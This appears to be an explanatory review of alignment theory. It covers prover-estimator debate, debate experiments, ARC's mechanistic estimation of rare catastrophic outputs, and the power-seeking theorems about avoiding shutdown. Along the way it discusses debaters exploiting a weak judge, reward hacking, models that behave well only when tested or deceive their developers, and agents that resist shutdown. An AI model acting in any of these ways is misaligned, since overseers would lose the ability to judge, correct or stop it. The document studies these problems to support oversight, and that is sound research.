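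1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The scoring rule compares Bob's earlier probability with the one that his new probabilities imply. Alice gains the difference if she named its direction correctly and loses it if she named the wrong one.
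5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2. In the last round, a human verdict takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 0.9, Alice calls this too high, and his probabilities for the subclaims imply only 0.6. On average, Alice gains 0.3 and Bob loses 0.3. The scoring rule multiplies these amounts by a weight that grows each round, so an honest Alice who catches an inconsistency late can still make up for earlier losses.

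This changes the outcome for the number N. Alice splits her claim into 100 subclaims, one for each range of possible factors. One range contains a factor, which makes its subclaim false, but neither debater has any idea which. Bob says that exactly one subclaim is false and gives each a 1 per cent chance of being the false one, so he puts the probability that any given subclaim is true at 0.99. If Alice always calls this estimate too low and a judge then checks the subclaim she picked, she gains 0.01 ninety-nine times in a hundred and loses 0.99 once, so she breaks even on average and cannot profit from an error she is unable to find herself.

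The theorem has two parts, both of which involve the number of rounds d and a number ρ that measures how sensitive Alice's argument is to errors. **Completeness** is the guarantee for an honest Alice. If she knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument's sensitivity is no more than ρ, her average score is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does. **Soundness** limits a dishonest Alice. For any strategy she adopts, some Bob can hold her average score to

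p/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where p is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can reduce by using more computation. If η is small enough, Alice does best by answering correctly.

To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct a suitable Bob, starting him with equal probabilities for every possibility. They look for any way Alice could, on average, distinguish his probabilities from the truth, and adjust his probabilities to remove each one they find. A standard result about gradient descent limits the number of adjustments, so the finished Bob is not too complex. But each adjustment requires the true answers, so nobody could carry out this procedure in practice. The proof shows that a good Bob exists but leaves open whether training would find one.

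This Bob may also require a lot of computation. The bound on his size grows as 2^(3q)/η², where q is the number of subclaims in each round. The factor 2^(3q) is about a billion for ten subclaims and about 10^90 for the 100 ranges in the example. The guarantee is therefore useful only for arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

### Stable and unstable arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step in an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε.

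Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug support it, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the supporting ones. If we choose that quarter at random, each supporting study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is always wrong, so ρ is 4. A mathematical proof with 100 steps is much less stable. If we choose one step at random and make it false, each step has only a 1/100 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion no longer follows, so ρ is 100.

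An honest Alice needs stability because Bob's defence against the false claim about N also works against a true but unstable argument. He can say that exactly one of the 100 steps in a correct proof is wrong and give each step a 1 per cent chance of being the wrong one. Each estimate is nearly right, so Alice gains little by challenging any of them, even though Bob is completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol cannot distinguish the two cases and rejects both arguments. Instability therefore makes debate less useful but does not let a dishonest Alice win.

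The original proof defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the truth of earlier ones, and the main theorem did not hold under that definition. Three theorists who joined the project, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the overall probability of each subclaim instead. An experiment would have been unlikely to reveal the error, because a failed training run has many possible causes.

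The same three theorists and Brown-Cohen then simplified the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In this version, Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to debate further. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim. If most of the 99 do not support it, she must have misdescribed at least 17 of them, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a lie if he picks one of those 66 at random. If she says that only 50 of the 99 support her, a single mistake could change the result, so Bob objects that the argument is too sensitive.

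Repeating this through five levels of argument takes on the order of 4⁵ (about 1,000) debates to catch a lie, whereas examining every branch would mean checking 99⁵ (about 9.5 billion) claims. The guarantee is also stronger than before, because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, for every individual question and not only on average.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, asking for verdicts but assuming nothing about how they relate to one another. Within that model, better rules alone will not extend debate to unstable arguments. Researchers still need to find out how people's judgements are related and how many important questions have stable arguments.

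### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes raised that last problem in June 2025, in a comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. Barnes praised the technical work but did not consider it "a substantial update about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem" in practice. The original difficulty was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes did not think the new protocol solved the examples from 2020.

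Jacob Pfau replied that many people might not have known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, and that those people should change their minds significantly. He seems right about the theory, since it was not obvious that a Bob of limited power could counter an obfuscated argument. But his reply does not answer Barnes's practical question. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge in the post that they have not resolved whether most questions have stable arguments. Barnes was also unsure how serious the original problem was, and thought it plausible that the method for building obfuscated arguments would not work for every claim.

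Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that the theory assumes the two have similar abilities, as two copies of one model would, and that a stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

Irving agreed with Barnes that the practical problem remained. He wrote that experiments since the original paper had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem", and he hoped to build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments directly. Barnes wanted experiments in which well-trained judges engage deeply with each debate, and wanted researchers to test whether judges reach the right answer very reliably. Many studies test only whether debate beats some baseline by a statistically significant margin. Showing this takes many debates, so each has to be short and cheap.

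### Experiments with human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of recent experiments as mixed. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates without full access to the text did not make judges more accurate on QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. In 2023, Michael and colleagues gave debaters a text that the judge could not see, and found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges in a similar setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results. But that same year, Kenton and colleagues found that debate without a hidden text did not consistently work better than asking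 the judge directly.

When a text is hidden from the judge, the honest debater can often settle a dispute by quoting a passage, just as the honest debater in the 2018 experiment could reveal a pixel of the hidden image. Good results in this setting show that debate can give the judge missing information, but obfuscated arguments arise when the reasoning itself is long.

Carro and colleagues removed the hidden text and tested whether debate can overcome a judge's existing beliefs, a worry Irving and colleagues raised in 2018. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. The researchers chose human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. The judges chose the correct statement 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. Consultancy did not improve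 accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. When several people judged together and their votes carried different weights, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though chance could explain the fall more easily than the rise. In groups of similar AI judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. This counts against the assumption that truth has a natural advantage, although the pattern reversed in more diverse groups.

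The improvement for human judges is statistically significant, but 57.6 per cent is far from the reliability Barnes wanted, since guessing would be right half the time. Each debater also had only three turns of at most 100 words, which left little room for an argument with hundreds of steps, so the experiment provides little evidence about obfuscation either way.

The finding in the title of *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) supports the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, the models sometimes produced more elaborate and higher-quality arguments when they defended views opposite to their own.

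### Training with debate

In most of these experiments, researchers told existing models to debate, but the theory is about models that training rewards for winning. According to Carro and colleagues, Arnesen and colleagues found in 2024 that training debaters against each other made judges more accurate. In 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker AI as judge. The debaters became more accurate but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

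*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares debate with ordinary training on an AI judge's scores, where a model can learn to score higher without getting better at the task. In debate training on mathematics, the judge's performance stayed stable, but accuracy levelled off below that of models trained on known correct answers. In early runs, the judge favoured long answers, so the critic soon dominated by writing at great length, and the researchers had to limit what it could write.

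One experiment in the paper tested the central claim from 2018 more directly. The researchers gave Bob the correct answer and rewarded him for convincing the judge of it, but his reward rose only slowly. Even a debater that knows the truth may struggle to learn to argue for it. The paper does not explain why debate kept the judge stable, and warns that the results may not carry over to subjects without clear right answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also reports a benefit for weak judges, but notes that a safety argument based on debate also needs assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments.

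### A prover and an estimator with a billion weights

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator to play the 2025 game. Both started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open language model with about a billion weights, and debated answers to QuALITY questions. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. Training ran for up to 100 rounds. Guan and Hou updated the estimator every round to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts, and the prover every fifth round, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour.

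Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's errors fluctuated without clearly improving, and its accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from that of the original model. Runs with models of 3 and 8 billion weights gave similar results. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-weight model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level.

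Guan and Hou describe this as degenerate play and blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what gradient-based training can learn. They call the failures structural and "not merely due to insufficient scale". But they also list model size as a limitation, along with shallow debates and the lack of any measure of obfuscation.

The experiment is not evidence against the theorem, because it did not meet the theorem's conditions. Completeness requires a prover that knows the answer to every subclaim and can find a stable way to split the question. A model that cannot produce relevant subclaims has no honest strategy of this kind to learn. Soundness guarantees only that a good estimator exists, so a poorly trained estimator does not contradict it. The prover was also updated only about 20 times, once every five rounds for 100 rounds. Its behaviour barely changed, so the training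 probably never came near any equilibrium.

Guan and Hou tested whether a straightforward version of the protocol is easy to train, and found that it was not for models of this size. This matters because the proof assumes that Bob can find a good response to Alice. The 8-billion-weight run only slightly weakens the explanation that the models were too small. It took four days to complete 120 rounds, so its prover also had few updates.

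A model would be large enough to test the theory if it could split claims sensibly and answer the subclaims before any debate training. Guan and Hou propose checking these abilities one at a time, first with fixed models and then with an estimator trained separately until its probabilities are accurate. They would wait until then to train the two together and add deep arguments with hidden errors, the case Brown-Cohen and Irving designed the protocol to handle.

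## The Alignment Research Center: estimating behaviour without sampling

A judge in a debate sees only what the debaters write, which may reveal little about how a model would behave on an input that nobody has tried. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to predict that behaviour from the model's weights. Until 2025 it treated the task mostly as a problem in mathematics, with no agreed measure of progress. It then adopted the numerical target of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. ARC has since proved a theorem about this target, built an algorithm that meets it for some networks, and opened a public contest in which outsiders found conditions where the algorithm does worse than sampling.

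### Heuristic estimators

In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether heuristic arguments could follow general rules, as proofs do. The presumption of independence means treating two quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason not to.

Mathematicians estimate the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, by starting from an assumption of independence. Near a large number N, about one number in ln N is prime. If we treat "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" as independent, the chance of both is 1/(ln N)², and adding this up gives about 2.6 million pairs below a billion. But the two events are related. If n is odd, then n + 2 is also odd, which doubles the estimate. A similar argument about divisibility by 3 lowers it by a quarter. Continuing through the other primes gives a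 total correction factor of about 1.32 and an estimate of about 3.425 million, compared with a true count of 3,424,506.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted an algorithm that could estimate any precisely defined quantity. Their "heuristic estimator" would take the quantity and a list of arguments, return a best guess, and revise it when someone added an argument. A network's chance of causing harm becomes such a quantity once someone specifies the inputs and what counts as harm. Proving anything useful about that chance may be hopeless, but a good estimate might still be possible.

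The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) earlier work described some partial methods but no general estimator, and it was hard to say how good a partial method had to be. *Competing with sampling*, published by ARC in November 2025, says that until then ARC had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress".

### Rare outputs of language models

One earlier project did have a benchmark. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton asked how often a small language model would choose a particular token on inputs drawn from a specified distribution. They picked tokens so rare that ordinary sampling would usually miss them.

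ARC compared two kinds of method for estimating how often a model produces a rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that lead to the token, then corrects the estimate for having favoured those inputs. Activation extrapolation fits a simple probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, then calculates how often those values would be extreme enough to produce the token. Activation extrapolation is closer to ARC's aim because it doesn't need a single example of the rare output. Both methods beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better.

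However, importance sampling depends on finding inputs that trigger the behaviour. This weakness matters for safety because a search may not find those inputs if the model hides its behaviour well.

### The matching sampling principle

The 2025 plan starts from a similar problem. Suppose developers have a detector for catastrophic outputs and want to train a model until the chance of it producing one is very small. They need to estimate that chance repeatedly during training. If catastrophes are rare, a random sample will almost always contain none, so the estimate will be zero whether the model is safe or not.

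Alignment Research Center gives an example of how knowing a network's structure could help. A detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Finding one by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. Estimating the three chances separately would take about a million inputs each, or 3 million in all. Samples of these sizes would contain only about one occurrence of each event, so the estimates would be rough. Either method would need a hundred times as many inputs to be accurate to about 10 per cent.

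The reduction in sampling depends entirely on independence. If a common cause raised the true chance to one in a billion, the estimate would be too low by a factor of a billion, and testing 3 million inputs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake. The evidence for independence therefore has to come from the network's structure.

ARC's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. For any network architecture there is an estimator, and for any weights there is an explanation about as long as the weights themselves or shorter. Given the weights, the explanation and any tolerance ε, the estimator meets three conditions:

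1. It takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. Its average squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what sampling achieves with 1/ε² inputs.
3. It is mechanistic.

In the problem as stated so far, the explanation could contain the answer. ARC prevents this by giving the network a second input, the context, and asking for the average output in a randomly chosen context. The explanation must be the same for every context, so it can't list all the answers.

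ARC has not formally defined "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the structure of the network, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20 bits, so it has 1,048,576 possible inputs, and the explanation of the network gives no reason to expect an average output other than zero. The estimator tries 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because the tested outputs add up to 100 and the expected average for the remaining inputs is still zero. If the network always outputs 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator is not allowed to answer 1 without that explanation.

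This makes sense for a network that might behave well only when someone is testing it, though it seems perverse for an ordinary one. The principle also needs this condition because sampling itself meets the first two. The content of the conjecture therefore depends entirely on an undefined word. ARC's researchers say they agree well enough in practice on which algorithms count, and anyone can measure an algorithm's speed and error.

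An explanation is useless if nobody can find it, a problem that also affects the soundness proof for prover-estimator debate. ARC's second version of the principle is meant to deal with this. Another algorithm tracks the network during training and builds the explanation as it goes, taking about as long as the training itself. Developers would pay roughly twice as much to train a model, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

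### From one neuron to a whole network

ARC's main algorithm, cumulant propagation, dates from the 2022 paper. It follows a few statistics that describe all the inputs at once through a network, instead of following individual inputs.

Take a neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are independent draws from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, the sum z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The neuron then applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average after this step is

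E[ReLU(z)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of it. Here μ = 0 and σ = 1, so the answer is φ(0), or 0.399. Sampling would need about 340,000 inputs to get within about 0.001 of it.

In the next layer, the neurons' inputs are no longer independent. Suppose two neurons compute a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x) from the same x, and a neuron in the second layer computes ReLU(a − b). Both a and b have mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. One is always zero when the other is positive, so their covariance is −0.159. If we ignore the covariance, a − b has a variance of 0.682, and the formula gives 0.329. Including it raises the variance to 1 and the estimate to 0.399, which is exact because a − b equals x.

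Covariances are not always enough for an accurate estimate. A second neuron computes ReLU(a + b), and a + b is the absolute value of x, with mean 0.798 and variance 0.363. The formula gives 0.824, but the true average is 0.798. The estimate is too high because the formula assumes a bell curve, whereas a + b is never negative and has a long right tail. Correcting for this lopsidedness brings the estimate down to 0.802.

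Means, covariances and this measure of lopsidedness are the first three orders of cumulants. For a Gaussian, all cumulants above the second order are zero, so the higher ones describe how far a distribution is from a bell curve. Cumulant propagation starts from the known cumulants of the input. At each layer it calculates how the weights change them, which takes only multiplication and addition, and then approximates the effect of the nonlinear function. At the last layer it outputs the mean.

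The researcher chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track. Larger values require more computation, since a layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, a 256 × 256 table of covariances and about 16.8 million third-order cumulants.

### A gain of a factor of the width

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to fully connected networks with random weights. It fixed the weights of one particular network and averaged over its inputs, whereas most theory about very wide networks fixes the input and averages over random weights.

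A layer of n neurons has about n² weights, so running a network of fixed depth once takes time proportional to n². Sampling needs 1/ε² runs, so its total time is proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved that, when ε² is no larger than about 1/n², their best algorithm takes only about n/ε². This is faster by a factor of n, apart from a constant that gets worse with depth. The proof assumes that the nonlinear function is a polynomial, which excludes ReLU, though they expect to be able to extend it.

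The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had to change the algorithm to reach this result. The covariance of two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, but the variance of a single neuron doesn't shrink with width. An approximation that is harmless for the small terms therefore leaves a fixed error in the large ones. ARC's analysis identified the terms that needed more careful treatment. In experiments with four hidden layers, the squared error of the corrected algorithm fell as 1/nᴷ, as predicted. Without the corrections, the error stopped falling as width increased. The basic method was four years old, but ARC found the missing details only once it was trying to beat sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* credits this new goal with the discovery.

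The theorem holds for sufficiently wide networks but doesn't specify the width required, so Wu and colleagues also tested ReLU networks of realistic size. They used about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. With 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling at compute budgets across seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the factor was about 1,000. With eight, the algorithm began to do worse than sampling once K reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling because the team had not optimised the code.

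The results on rare events are closer to ARC's purpose. Wu and colleagues replaced the last nonlinear step with a test of whether a value exceeded 3, so that the average output became the probability of a rare event. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples takes. With that many samples, sampling is worse than always guessing zero for any probability below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's error stayed under 30 per cent for probabilities 100 times lower than that threshold, around two in a million. It beat the other methods they tried down to probabilities almost 10,000 times lower than the threshold.

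Wu and colleagues also trained a network directly on the estimates. A student network with eight neurons per layer learned to imitate a random teacher with sixteen, without seeing any sample inputs. It learned slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. One reason they suggest is that the guarantees hold for random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as soon as it starts to learn.

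### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

Within weeks after the paper appeared in May 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited outsiders to improve on these algorithms. Entrants received the weights of random ReLU networks and had to estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd, the company that ran the contest, scored them on squared error and on how much of a fixed budget of operations they used. ARC wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. Because entrants could use any method, including sampling, the contest could produce evidence against that view.

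The warm-up round used eight layers of 256 neurons. The first phase raised the number of layers to 32, and the whole contest offered more than $150,000 in prizes, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) states that the best methods at this depth "tended to be based on variations of sampling".

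The scores below come from entrants' self-published reports, and lower scores are better. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports a score of 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ for plain sampling and 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ for its own method, which runs the network on a fixed set of very evenly spaced inputs instead of random ones. Another entrant's *Phase 1 write-up* describes a stabilised form of cumulant propagation that scored 9.97 × 10⁻⁷, worse than plain sampling.

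jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a survey written with the help of a language model, covers a more direct comparison. A team called Puffi improved ARC's third-order algorithm and cut its error by 77 per cent on 30 test networks. The error was still 7.94 times that of evenly spaced inputs, which implies that ARC's own version was about 35 times worse. Puffi did better by combining the two approaches. It ran the network on evenly spaced inputs, then used cumulants from the first nine layers to correct the result, which reduced the error by about 18 per cent.

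The survey also describes an entrant's proof that, for infinitely wide networks of this depth, no fixed set of that many inputs with positive weights can beat the evenly spaced set by more than 0.03 per cent. Larger gains would have to come from another approach, such as using the weights of the particular network.

These reports may not represent the whole field. An earlier instalment of the survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, notes that one entrant counted 864 submissions that scored better than their own, and almost none of these had a published description.

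For the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, explicitly to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The results reversed. 504aldo, who ranked about tenth at the time, reports in the self-published *Everything we tried* that cumulant methods beat sampling by a factor of about 200.

Wu and colleagues had conjectured that the algorithm's squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. This ratio accounts for the order of the results fairly well:

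| Test | Width n | Layers L | L/n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 256 | 2 | 1/128 | cumulants better by about 1,000 |
| Wu and colleagues | 256 | 4 | 1/64 | cumulants better by 10 to 100 |
| Wu and colleagues | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | cumulants worse at K = 4 |
| Contest, phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | sampling variants better |
| Contest, phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | cumulants better by about 200 |

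The second phase had the same ratio as the main experiment in the paper. The change of shape made the contest more useful for improving cumulant methods but a weaker test of whether they beat sampling in general. The failure at 32 layers still stands, and ARC's theorem does not rule it out because the theorem fixes the depth and lets the width grow. Prizes depend on a private re-run with new networks, and all the scores above are from before that re-run.

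Entrants also found a regularity that theorists could try to explain. At the contest's size, the paper's third-order algorithm would have used 3.7 times the permitted budget, so 504aldo had to find ways to do the same calculation with less computation. While doing so, 504aldo found that much of the information in the fourth-order cumulants could be rebuilt from the covariances with a single number per layer. This roughly halved the error without extra computation, and 504aldo does not know why it works. Another entrant tested the pattern and found that it almost disappeared in deeper layers. The two had measured different objects, and 504aldo corrected the description.

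### A formal substitute for "mechanistic"

While the contest was running, ARC was also trying to remove the undefined word "mechanistic" from its principle. It conjectured that a mechanistic estimator can always do slightly better than sampling, not just match it. With N samples, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the corresponding sum finite. If so, researchers could perhaps have searched for estimators with this exactly defined property instead of arguing about which ones were mechanistic. AI systems are also much better at working towards a formal target than an informal one.

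Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in December, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that this had failed. They had found estimators with the property for several problems and were about to publish after six months of work when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. The counterexample, which they verified in Lean, disproves one precise form of the conjecture, and they think the main form is very likely false too. The property was an imperfect substitute anyway, because some sampling methods with evenly spaced inputs have it without being mechanistic.

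Hilton and colleagues say the result only slightly lowers their confidence in the matching sampling principle, because the counterexample does not apply to it. The project took about a person-year, and they think choosing it was a strategic mistake even given what they knew at the start, since they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since moved effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

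### Trained networks

Most of ARC's successes so far involve random weights, not trained ones. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and each training step is an inductive step. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extended the base case to other problems without learned parameters, such as estimating what fraction of possible assignments satisfies a random logical formula.

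Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their internal values are close to Gaussian, so the low-order cumulants contain most of the information. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, which the algorithm would drop. ARC proposes giving the algorithm advice that identifies which ones to keep, and updating that advice at every training step. In November 2025, ARC reported substantial progress, but not a solution, on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the last set of weights.

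The behaviour of even tiny trained networks is difficult to estimate without sampling. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of such networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights. One has 432 weights and finds the position of the second-largest number in a list of ten. Hilton would consider a mechanistic estimate that matched sampling on this network "a major research breakthrough". The largest network in the collection that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

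In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in June 2026, Michael Winer describes what else is missing. He writes only for himself. ARC has no general way to recognise the structure that training adds to a network or to turn that structure into advice. Examining the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns more from its code than from running it. If a model's weights could end up like that, analysing them would be hopeless, so ARC plans to record the structure while training creates it.

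Real inputs are another problem. The experiments use Gaussian inputs, but nobody can deduce how often users ask a chatbot for help with homework rather than advice about relationships. Winer would accept sampling to estimate this, because nothing has shaped users' questions to look good to the model's developers, whereas training has shaped the model to do so and perhaps to deceive them. ARC has spent little time on this problem, or on deciding what behaviour to reward. ARC also hopes to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, but Winer could not explain how that would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could.

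Winer thinks the work on structure most needs toy examples. ARC does not yet have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". In Winer's view, a few good examples would be a major success, and "continued failure will be a huge red flag". Winer sets no deadline for finding one.

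## Power-seeking theorems and natural abstractions: proofs long before tests

The Alignment Research Center worked for about three years before it adopted a benchmark that its methods could fail. Two other lines of alignment theory went at least as long without one. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about whether AI systems will seek power, and John Wentworth developed a theory of why different minds might form the same concepts. They hoped to learn about future AI systems, but they did not begin by checking whether trained networks meet the assumptions of the proofs.

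### Counting reward functions

Money, influence and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, and many alignment researchers worry that it would lead a capable AI to seek power whatever its goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2021) gives conditions under which a version of this is provable.

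The power-seeking theorems use a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man without its usual scoring. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him and the game ends. Suppose that if he goes right, he can end the game at either an apple or a cherry. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, list the six ways of assigning rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings:

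| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Going right is best in four of the six cases. If the ghost is best under some assignment, swapping its reward with the cherry's makes going right best. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favour right as left. If there were 999 endings on the right and all the rewards were different, only one assignment in 1,000 would favour left.

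The general theorem is about long-run behaviours, each of which records how often an agent visits every state over an unlimited time. Let D and D′ be two sets of behaviours open to the agent, and suppose that exchanging some states in pairs turns D′ into part of D. In the example, D′ is the ghost and D is the two fruits. Suppose also that no other behaviour that could be best shares a state with either set. Then, for any reward function R,

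N(D better than D′) ≥ N(D′ better than D),

where N counts the ways of reassigning R's rewards among the states. Shutdown is usually a state that the agent can never leave, so it offers only one behaviour. If the agent has other places where it could stay, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, in the sense that they are at least as numerous as those that favour it.

The theorem assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. A companion result covers agents that discount future rewards, but it requires a symmetry that is harder to find in real environments.

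Turner and colleagues also gave power a definition. The power of a state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where γ is the discount rate, V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and the average is over many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

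An optimal agent does not always seek power in this sense. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the published paper, and Vanessa Kosoy found a subtle problem with how Turner had interpreted an early theorem, as Turner explained in a follow-up post under the name TurnTrout. The published paper includes an environment where one move leads to more power than another (3/4 versus 2/3) but is optimal only half as often, because gaining the extra power is a detour for most goals. Careful reading was enough to catch the mistake because it concerned what followed from the mathematics.

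### Whether the count applies to trained systems

We need two more assumptions to get from the theorem to a prediction about a trained system. The first is that developers are about as likely to end up with one reassignment of the rewards as with another. The second is that training produces a policy close to optimal for the reward they chose.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that the first assumption is doubtful. They explain in a footnote that "most" weights every reassignment equally, although some are more likely in practice, and add in the discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this assumption "designer neutrality" and argues that it leaves out what happens when people do choose the reward function, which is what we want to know.

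Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes someone who can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping is best in only a quarter of the possible ways to reassign these numbers among the four actions, but that doesn't mean the person was lucky to turn out helpful. Adding more crimes to the list would lower the fraction without making anyone more likely to commit one.

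Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how a modeller divides the world into states. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the Pac-Man example, replacing the ghost with ten harmless endings would make left the best move in ten cases out of twelve.

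A defender could accept the conclusion, but then developers could make agents safe by building them a Dreamland. Or the defender could reply that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as nearly the same. This reply is more plausible, but it gives up the equal weighting that produced the original result.

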